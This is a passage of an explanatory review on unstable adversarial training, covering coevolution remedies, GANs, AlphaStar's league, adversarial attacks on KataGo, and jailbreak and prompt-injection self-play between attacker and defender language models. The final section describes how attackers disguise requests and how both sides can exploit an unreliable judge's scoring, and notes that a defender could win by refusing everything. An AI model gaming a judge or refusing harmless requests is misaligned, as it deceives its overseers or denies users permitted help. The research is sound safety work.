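The marker normally counts for 90% of a player's fitness. If a player reaches a target score against the marker but falls short of it against the current opponents, the marker's weight drops towards 50%, which penalizes players that have specialized in beating the marker. The marker changes only after at least a quarter of the players have exceeded the target for several generations in a row, and its replacement must also have survived for several generations. In the rock-paper-scissors test, both periods were five generations, because the algorithm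 replaced 20% of the population at a time.

That test used two populations of 100. With the marker, the average strategy settled close to the equilibrium. Plain coevolution and the hall of fame kept cycling, and a method that updated players by the Pareto rule stagnated. Populations of 50 were less stable, perhaps because scores are noisier with fewer opponents.

Shi and colleagues then tested a more elaborate version on rock-paper-scissors games with 3, 100 and 1,000 moves, running each method 30 times. This version adjusts the target automatically and draws its markers from an archive of past players, so it is partly a hall of fame. They measured each strategy's distance from the equilibrium using Kullback–Leibler divergence.

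| Method | 3 moves | 100 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker Gene Method | 0.0005 | 0.0043 | 0.0108 |
| Same search without the marker | 0.0882 | 0.0122 | 0.0114 |
| PSRO | 0.0007 | 0.0117 | 0.0011 |
| Fictitious play | 0.00002 | 4.59 | 5.97 |

The second row is a useful control because it uses the same learning method and leaves out only the marker and its rules. Without them, the strategies ended slightly further from the equilibrium than they started in all three games. Adding them reduced the distance by 99% in the smallest game and 62% in the middle one, but only 4% in the largest. The random starting strategies in the two larger games were already close to the equilibrium, so the low final distances there are less impressive than they look.

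Shi and colleagues describe their method as the only one that performed well throughout, but the results in the table don't support this. Fictitious play was far more precise with three moves, and PSRO was about ten times closer to the equilibrium with 1,000 moves. The marker does seem to reduce cycling, and it adds only about one game per player in each generation. But the evidence comes mainly from small or artificial games, and the mathematical analysis covers stability near an equilibrium, not how to reach one in an arbitrary game.

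### Four remedies on the same robots

The most thorough direct comparison is Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca's *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. In each episode, a predator robot chased a prey robot around a square arena with 3-meter sides for up to 1,000 time steps. The prey's wheels could turn about 18% faster than the predator's to keep the contest balanced. Predators scored more the sooner they touched the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

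All four methods used the same evolution strategy. It creates 40 slightly altered copies of a neural network, tests each copy against ten opponents and moves the network's weights in the direction of the changes that scored well. The methods differ mainly in where the opponents come from:

- **Archive** is a hall of fame. It draws the ten opponents at random from the best robots of all earlier generations.
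- **Maxsolve\*** limits this archive to 25,000 robots. To make room, it removes robots that do no better than some other stored robot against the opponents of any phase of the run.
- **Archive\*** evolves ten separate lineages on each side, and all of them contribute to one shared archive.
- **Generalist** has no archive but keeps 80 robots on each side. Every 20 generations, it picks ten at random and trains copies of them against ten strong opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents and lets the best ones replace the worst robots that they outperform.

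The Generalist method uses the other 70 opponents much as a machine-learning developer uses validation data. A change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the rest is only local progress, and the method can reject it. This check takes little extra computation, since the test games add less than a tenth to the number of training games, going by the figures in the published pseudocode.

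Each method had ten runs of 75 billion time steps, including those spent on testing. Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of every run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey.

| Method | Mean score of predators | Mean score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive\* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

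The Generalist robots were significantly better than those from every other method, both as predators and as prey. Archive\* was significantly better than Archive, but Maxsolve\* was not. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods, and two Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators. Individual results had standard deviations of around 0.4, so a robot with a good mean score could still do badly against some opponents.

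All four methods made progress overall, including against opponents from later in the run. Only the Generalist method improved in every phase. The others sometimes got worse before improving again. For example, the final Archive robots did steadily better the older their opponents were, but only against opponents from the last four of the ten phases.

Archive\* and Archive differ mainly in the number of lineages, so comparing them gives fairly direct evidence that variety in the archive helps. This evidence is stronger because the ten lineages had to share the same computing budget. It is less clear why the Generalist method succeeded, because it has more robots, stronger training opponents and the test against the full population, and the study didn't vary these separately.

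The study also has no plain coevolution condition. It compares only remedies, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on using none. The robots might have made progress without a remedy, because their cameras had a view in all directions, and in Nolfi and Floreano's earlier experiments a wide field of view for the prey was enough to turn cycling into progress. Nolfi and Pagliuca also note that their optimizer has momentum, so it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier improvements, which may help to preserve old abilities. The results are a good reason to test new players on held-out opponents, but they don't prove that doing so prevented cycling.

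### Matching the remedy to the symptom

The table lists a first remedy for each common symptom. Several failures can occur in the same run, so it makes sense to change one thing at a time and repeat the tests against saved checkpoints and outside opponents after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player loses rematches with opponents it used to beat | Forgetting | Hall of fame | Extra games and growing storage |
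| Each version beats the last, but old strategies keep returning | Cycling | Nash memory or PSRO, using the whole mixture | Payoff tables, and for PSRO a training run per added strategy |
| The average strategy is good, but the latest one keeps circling | Unstable updates | Optimistic or regularized updates | Extra settings, and regularization can shift the resting point |
| One side wins nearly every contest | Disengagement | A handicap or reduced virulence | An altered game or weaker attackers |
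| Most opponents give every player the same result | Uninformative opponents | Rewards for distinctions | Bookkeeping, but no extra games |
| Players in the population have become nearly identical | Loss of diversity | Fitness sharing or several lineages | Protection for weak specialists, or less training per lineage |
| New players beat current opponents but do worse against others | Over-specialization | A test on held-out opponents before acceptance, or some random opponents in training | Extra test games, or fewer games against strong opponents |
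| Players replace each other often without improving | Drift caused by luck | More games per comparison | Computing time |

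## Evidence from image generators, StarCraft and Go

Most tests of these remedies used small games, simulated robots or players with at most a few thousand weights. Larger neural networks learn by gradient descent instead of random mutation, so when their training stalls or cycles, a weak search method is less likely to be the cause. Results from these networks also show whether remedies that work in rock-paper-scissors also work for programs that beat professional players.

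### Image generators

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, takes real and generated images and estimates the probability *D* that each is real. The discriminator is trained to maximize the average of ln *D* over real images plus the average of ln(1 − *D*) over generated ones. The generator is trained to minimize the same sum, so the game is zero-sum.

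If a kind of image makes up a share *a* of the real images and a share *b* of the generated ones, the discriminator's best output is *a*/(*a* + *b*). At the equilibrium, the generator produces every kind of image as often as it occurs among the real images, and the discriminator always outputs 1/2.

A small example shows how training can miss this equilibrium. Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator produces only perfect cats. The best discriminator then gives cats a probability of being real of 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, and dogs a probability of 1. The generator's best response is to produce only dogs. The discriminator then gives dogs 1/3 and cats 1, and the generator goes back to cats. Iterated best response produces the same endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

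GAN developers regularly saw mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image, and oscillation, in which it moves from one kind to another without ever covering them all. Each image may look excellent, so a developer who checks images only one at a time can miss either problem.

GANs also suffered from disengagement. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes generated images. The generator is trained to minimize ln(1 − *D*), where *D* is the probability the discriminator assigns to an image being real. The slope of this function with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size *D*, so an image rated 1% likely to be real provides only 1% of the largest possible signal. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximize ln *D* instead, which gives a slope of 1 − *D*, or 99% in this case. This restores the signal, but the two networks'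 objectives are no longer exact opposites, so the game is not zero-sum.

Most of the fixes that became common changed how the networks were scored or updated, not which opponents they trained against. The Wasserstein GAN of 2017 replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and limited how steeply that score can change, so the generator still learns something when the discriminator recognizes every fake. Later versions limited the steepness in other ways. Many developers also gave the two networks different learning rates and used a running average of the generator's recent weights as the final generator. Averaging weights is risky in general, but it often works here, presumably because the recent generators are similar. Optimistic updates, which make the players in the *xy* example spiral inwards, were much less common.

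Some developers changed the opponent by showing the discriminator images generated earlier in training as well as new ones. The stored images work like a small hall of fame. In the example, a discriminator that sees equal numbers of old cats and new dogs outputs 1/2 for both, so switching back to cats would not improve the generator's score.

Coevolution researchers went further and trained whole populations. In *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues place generators and discriminators on a square grid. Each cell trains its networks against those in its neighborhood for a few generations and keeps the best. Because the neighborhoods overlap, a successful network spreads gradually instead of immediately taking over the whole population. The algorithm also evolves a set of weights for combining the generators, and returns the best mixture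 it finds. The theory recommends a mixture because a generator that draws only cats and another that draws only dogs form an equilibrium together if each supplies half the images. Skoulakis and colleagues mention a different design, in which only the generators go through variation and selection, while the discriminator learns by gradient descent and acts as their environment.

Population methods never displaced the fixes that needed less compute, and since the early 2020s diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images, so it has a fixed target and no opponent. Researchers therefore mostly solved the problem of unstable adversarial training in image generation by removing the adversary. Developers of game-playing programs can't do that, because their programs have to beat opponents.

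### Sampling older opponents

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies in four contests: a race between two agents to goals on opposite sides of the arena, sumo wrestling, a penalty shootout, and a contest in which one agent tried to block the other's way.

When Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against the latest version of its opponent, one agent got ahead early and the other never recovered. When they instead drew a random older version of the opponent for every game, training was more stable and the resulting players were more robust. This fits the earlier account of disengagement. An agent that has fallen behind still meets opponents it can beat, so it can still learn from its results, while the leading agent must keep beating strategies that its current opponent has given up.

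Two other choices probably helped. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, because an agent that can't walk almost never wins by chance. In sumo, both agents lost 1,000 points for a draw, as many as for a defeat. This meant the game was not strictly zero-sum, but it kept the agents from settling into the draws that Pollack and Blair warned about.

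*CompetEvo* (2024), which trains the agents' bodies along with their behavior, still uses this method, sampling past opponents uniformly with an adjustable limit on their age. It gives the same reason for avoiding lopsided contests, and adds that they also harm the winning side, whose strategy never becomes robust.

### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. Each plays one of three races with different units and buildings. Many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others, so plain self-play may cycle through the same strategies without improving.

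*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar dealt with this. The networks first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. They then continued training in a league made up of twelve agents with different roles and frozen copies of earlier agents.

| Agents | Opponents | Return to the imitation stage |
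|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | Themselves and each other (35%), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and past main agents they can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | The current main agents, or often their older versions while the exploiter wins less than 20% | Each time they add a copy to the league |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | 25% chance each time they add a copy |

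An exploiter added a frozen copy of itself to the league once it beat its targets in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit. It did not have to play well overall. A main exploiter only had to find a weakness in the main agents, which then had to train against it. In effect, this repeated the fresh-adversary test throughout training. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle.

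Fictitious play draws past opponents uniformly, which wastes many games on players the agent already beats. AlphaStar instead chose opponent *B* for agent *A* with a probability proportional to *f*(*x*), where *x* is the share of games that *A* wins against *B*. The usual choice was *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, which favors the hardest opponents, more strongly as *p* increases. Struggling main agents and exploiters used *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favors opponents of about equal strength. The second formula has the same form as the count of distinctions, *k*(*m* − *k*), that coevolution researchers use to reward informative opponents.

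Suppose the league contains three past players and the agent wins 95%, 50% and 20% of its games against them. Uniform sampling gives each a third of the games. With *p* = 1, the first formula gives them 4%, 37% and 59%, and the second gives them 10%, 55% and 35%.

### What the league added to self-play

To test these choices, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race. The first set used a league of only main agents and varied how those agents chose opponents.

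| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past players | 1,540 | 71% |

The Elo formula in this study uses base *e* instead of the usual 10, so a given rating lead corresponds to a lower win rate than in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of games instead of 91%.

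Self-play was rated only 21 points below the mixture, a difference that corresponds to a win rate of 51%. But on average over the run, the self-play agent lost more than half its games against at least one of its past versions. This is the forgetting that coevolution researchers had described, and as in the Othello experiments, it barely shows up in a measure of average strength.

Uniform sampling had a low rating even though it is the method closest to fictitious play. Robinson's theorem guarantees convergence only in the long run, and these runs were short. With a realistic amount of training, a method with no convergence guarantee produced a much stronger player.

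Adding exploiters helped more than adding past opponents. The rating was 1,540 with main agents alone, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. The total gain corresponds to winning about 67% of games. Vinyals and colleagues also measured how whole leagues perform when each side plays its best mixture of players, which reflects how exploitable a league is. This result rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62% as the two types of exploiter were added.

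These gains may be somewhat overstated. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which favored agents that had trained against exploiters. Each exploiter is also an extra agent to train, so the bigger leagues presumably used more computing power.

Human data made an even larger difference. An agent trained without it reached a rating of 149. Starting from human play raised this to 1,020, and a penalty for moving away from human play during reinforcement learning raised it to 1,400. Rewards for following particular human strategies brought it to 1,540. The penalty resembles the regularization that stabilizes the *xy* game, but Vinyals and colleagues used it mainly to keep the agents exploring a variety of sensible strategies, since random changes almost never produce the thousands of coordinated steps that a new strategy needs. The league's success is therefore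 evidence for the value of both good opponents and a good starting point.

After 44 days of training, with almost 900 frozen players in the league, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. There was also encouraging evidence against cycling. An equilibrium mixture of all the players in the league put most of its weight on recent ones, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against 17 held-out strategies. But the human opponents did not know who they were playing and could not study the program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is when someone plays it repeatedly.

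According to Zhang and colleagues, several later studies, the most recent from 2024, have refined league training. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses the opponent and the game environment together, so that an agent practices against each opponent in the settings where the agent is weakest.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far better than any human when it searches enough positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained new opponents solely to beat it. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

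An untrained network loses every game against KataGo, so the adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved, and then against KataGo with more search. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo in particular.

The first adversary exploited a technicality about when the game ends. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from ending games early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a second adversary with a much more serious exploit. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays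 above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before it.

This second adversary was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits (positions searched per move), a setting at which KataGo already plays well above human level. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 47 percentage points. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

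The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which is a poor Go player. This is a clear rock-paper-scissors loop in a game that people play seriously, whereas the loops in Cauwet and Teytaud's tournament contained ties or very narrow wins.

Programs from other training runs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. A strong human player learned the method from the game records and used it, without help from a computer, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Cross-tests between independent runs would probably have missed the weakness, because programs trained in the same way shared it.

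### Three defenses that failed

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the exploit was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, and it lost all 50 against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same exploit.

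*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested two other defenses as well as this one, which it tested after more than twice as much training. The table shows how often adversaries won against each version of the program.

| Defense | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
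| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
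| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defense comes closest to coevolution. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the new defender. This worked well by the usual checks. With at least modest search, each defender beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. The attackers also generally beat the earlier defenders. The results show no sign that either side forgot old opponents or returned to old strategies.

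The final defender still lost to new attackers. In Miconi's terms, training produced historical progress without enough global progress. A developer who tested the final defender only against the eight attackers it had met would have called it robust. Keeping the old attackers in an archive would not have helped, because the defender already beat them all. It needed a way to generalize from the attacks it had seen to slightly different ones.

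All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. These differences don't matter to human players, who can defend against every version in the same way. KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the study. Ring-shaped groups have an enormous number of variations but are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them. An attacker needs only one variation that works, so on this view each round of defense fixes one of a very large number of weaknesses.

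The third defense tested whether the weakness comes from the type of network rather than self-play. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small local patterns and might therefore fail to recognize a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to about the level of the best human players. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker, and even the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. The convolutional network is therefore an unlikely cause, and self-play remains a leading explanation, since a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. KataGo's developers have since added transformers to the program, but these results give no reason to expect that this change alone will remove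 the weakness.

Still, the defenses made attacking harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where it stopped improving. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. Finding those attacks is the obstacle, since the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders in the nine rounds.

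Recent research has looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for varied game situations in which a player makes serious mistakes. It doesn't train an adversary and works with any kind of player. These situations could serve as training positions, much like the ones KataGo's developers added by hand. But they wouldn't replace testing against a trained adversary, because a real opponent also has to be able to bring them about.

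### Do cycles disappear near the top?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes the best argument that these problems can fade as programs get stronger. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and widest at middling skill. It narrows again towards the best play, where the stronger player usually wins regardless of style.

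Cycles among strategies of middling skill can be extremely long. In Go, two players could use their first moves to exchange coded messages of about 1,000 bits, then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. Any pattern of wins and losses among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies is therefore possible, including a single cycle containing all of them. But nobody who wants to win would play like this, so such cycles need not affect a program that starts out fairly strong.

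Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that diversity can guarantee progress. They sort strategies into clusters by computing an equilibrium, removing every strategy it uses, and repeating with the rest. If a training population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. The clusters shrink towards the top, so a smaller population is enough there. This would explain why KataGo could become superhuman through self-play while AlphaStar needed a league.

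The experiments tested the idea on nine real games, with about 1,000 players for each. Each round of training replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest available player that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size reached the best player in almost every experiment. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population size helped.

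On this view, cycling is a problem of mediocre players, and developers can overcome it with more training and enough variety. Wang and colleagues regard their results as evidence against this view, since their loop includes a program that beats professionals. Their objection is strong, but it weakens some parts of the argument more than others.

The Go result is most damaging to the simplest version of the theory, which divides strategies into layers and has every strategy in a higher layer beat every strategy in a lower one. Players who beat each other in a circle must then share a layer. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so all three would share a layer, and a player's layer would indicate very little about its skill. The version with clusters is consistent with the result because it compares only the best mixtures of whole clusters, so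 a weak cluster can contain one strategy that beats a particular member of a strong cluster.

The Go results show that KataGo is much further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests. They don't show that cycles exist at the very top, where no adversary could exploit a perfect player. But even if cycles become rarer near perfect play, exactly as Czarnecki and colleagues describe, a developer can't tell from a program's rating whether it has reached that level.

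Their experiments could hardly have revealed this. The Go test used a 3×3 board and standard search programs that differed in their amount of search and random seeds. Some of these programs tried to lose, and none had trained to exploit another. Cebra and Strang use the Go adversaries to illustrate how the choice of players can hide a game's cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learning algorithm may meet its training goal with a weak, highly exploitable strategy, and that this problem may affect algorithms more than people. They cite the exploiters in AlphaStar's league and the weaknesses that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2.

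The evidence from KataGo counts against the claim that scale is enough. KataGo remained vulnerable after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, even when it searched ten million visits per move. The claim about diversity remains open, because KataGo learned from self-play and the nine-round defense added only nine variations on one kind of attack, far short of the full cluster that the theorem requires. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying policy-space response oracles, which might discover ring attacks on their own and train the system to resist them. AlphaStar's exploiters are a good reason to think that more variety would help. But nobody can list every style of play at a given level of Go, so a developer cannot check whether a population is large enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

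## Attacker and defender language models trained together

In the Go experiments, the rules determined who won. When one language model attacks another, a third model usually has to judge the result, and its verdict becomes the reward for both sides. Most of this research deals with two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

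In each round of training, an attacker model writes an input, a defender model responds, and a judge scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write inputs like those that succeeded, and the defender more likely to give responses like those that scored well. The distribution of inputs the defender trains on therefore changes as the attacker learns.

Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one model as both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites some of the harmful ones to look innocent and some of the harmless ones to look suspicious. A classifier then judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the defender's response is harmful and whether that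 response is a refusal. The training includes harmless requests because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* rewards helpfulness on harmless requests for the same reason. It also first trains the attacker alone, because a model with safety training tends to refuse to write attacks.

Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker, GPT-Red, on a much larger scale, with about as much compute as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one designated part of what the defender reads, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them, but only the final attack is scored, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward.

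### How much a learning attacker adds

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes AdvGame, a method that trains separate attacker and defender models, and tests whether the attacker needs to learn at all. In one condition, the attacker learned only to write in the required format, not to make its attacks succeed. The table shows the percentage of attacks from three fixed test sets that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

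| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Attacker that doesn't learn to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Attacker that learns throughout | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Between 82% and 99% of the improvement came without a learning attacker. Letting the attacker learn halved the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

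Self-RedTeam's own comparison shows a larger advantage for an attacker that learns. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B, 51.4% after training on a fixed set of requests and 27.2% after self-play. However, the fixed set apparently contained only plain requests, so the comparison combines the benefit of seeing disguised requests with the benefit of an attacker that adapts. When both methods also included training on ordinary conversations, the success rates were closer, at 50.5% for the fixed set and 37.2% for self-play. On DAN, the gap disappeared.

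Freezing the defender instead harms the attacker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The self-play attacks were also harder for the base model to predict. The researchers interpret this as a sign of novelty, but clumsy writing would have the same effect. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained against.

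### Random and fixed opponents in language games

These safety experiments don't include a random attacker, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a random opponent in *SPIRAL*, a study of language models playing games. They trained models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, and compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a player that moves at random and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player made performance collapse. Training against the fixed language models improved performance at first, but the gains then levelled off.

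The collapse doesn't fit well with the usual explanation for such failures, that the opponent is too easy to beat. Against a stronger Gemini model, random play won 24.5% of games at tic-tac-toe and 31.3% at poker, while the untrained language model won only 17.5% and 21.5%, so the random player wasn't an easy opponent at the start. Liu, Yu and colleagues liken the rewards it produced to random rewards, but they don't test whether this explains the collapse. Random opponents don't always cause such a collapse, since training against random strategies in Othello produced players that performed well on average.

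The study also reports that the model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5% during training, which Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret as exploitation of a fixed opponent. In self-play, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as continued improvement. Neither conclusion follows from the win rates alone. A model that was really improving would also win more often against Gemini, and win rates near 50% in self-play could reflect progress, cycling or a standstill. If the model reliably won 51.7% of games against each version from 16 steps earlier and these gains added up, the model after 384 steps would beat the starting model in about 84% of games. Playing those two versions against each other would test this.

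Tests outside the games provide better evidence. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, so self-play taught it something useful, but these tests don't measure how exploitable it is as a player.

### Is the game zero-sum?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum version of the attack game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every input. The defender scores −1 for a harmful response and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. It can guarantee at least 0 by always refusing, so its equilibrium score must also be at least 0. If some input produced a harmful response, the attacker could lower that score to −1 by sending only that input, so the two models would not be at equilibrium.

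Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. A response also counts as "safe" whenever the judge accepts it. The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each input, but language models choose responses partly at random. For such a defender, the argument guarantees only that the average score on each input is at least 0. If good responses score 1 and harmful ones score -1, a defender could respond harmfully one time in ten to an input that the attacker doesn't use and still average 0.8.

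The actual rewards also include terms that aren't zero-sum. Both players earn points for correct formatting, and the attacker earns points for preserving the intent of the original request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that these terms act as rules both players must follow, and that if the penalties for breaking them are strong enough, the solution stays close to that of the zero-sum game. As indirect evidence that the penalties were strong enough, they report that the judge rated nearly all the defender's responses harmless by the end of training.

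*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* rejects the zero-sum design because it makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker whose reward is the opposite of the defender's can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. The paper's method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so gibberish is a bad result for both players.

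No experiment isolates the effect of this change. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores several outputs for the same request relative to each other. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 22.3% of the time against this version of AdvGame. But the AdvGame version also gave the attacker and the defender separate weights, so either change could explain the difference.

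GPT-Red's training included both zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. In the zero-sum jailbreak games, the attacker tried to raise a harmfulness score that the defender tried to lower. Many of the prompt-injection games weren't zero-sum because the defender also had a task to finish.

### What the defender can't see

Rock-paper-scissors players choose their moves at the same time, but the defender receives the attack before it responds. If it could also identify the intent behind every input, the best response to each input wouldn't depend on the attacker's strategy, and the defender would have no reason to cycle. The argument that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium relies on this idealization.

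The defender moves second, but it sees only the text. Suppose the same wording can express either a harmful request or a harmless one. If the defender helps, the attacker earns more by using the wording for harmful requests. Once the defender learns to refuse it, the attacker earns more by using it for harmless requests, which gives the defender a reason to start helping again. Training can therefore cycle wherever the wording leaves the intent unclear.

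### Rewards from an unreliable judge

Both players can gain from the judge's mistakes unless their rewards are exact opposites, in which case an error that helps one hurts the other. AdvGame normally has a judge pick the better of two responses. When the judge instead scored each response separately, both players' rewards were higher during training, but the defender did worse on fixed test sets. The attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. Each training run's reward curve came from its own judge, so the higher curve reflected a more generous or more easily fooled judge rather than a better defender. Using a smaller model as the judge also raised the rewards.

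Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked for overfitting to one judge by changing the judge. A defender trained with a different classifier did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained with the original classifier, even though most of the tests used the original classifier. Attack success also fell when other models were the judges. This is good evidence against simple overfitting, although different judges may make some of the same mistakes.

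Wallace and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using tasks that a program can check, such as never revealing a secret number. For jailbreaks, which a model has to judge, they reject attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the defender to translate it or change its form. Otherwise, the attacker could score well without getting any new harmful help.

### One model or two

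When one model plays both attacker and defender, an update that improves its attacks may also change its defense. The model can still learn to behave differently in each role because its instructions tell it which one it is playing, but training in one role may interfere with training in the other.

Liu, Yu and colleagues observed a severe failure that may be of this kind. Policy-gradient training can compare each result with a baseline, an estimate of the model's usual result. In a run without baselines, the model's written reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Separate baselines for each game and role prevented the collapse. The researchers don't report a run with a single baseline shared by both roles, so it isn't clear whether the baselines had to be separate. Self-RedTeam also adjusts rewards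 separately for each role, which its developers found critical.

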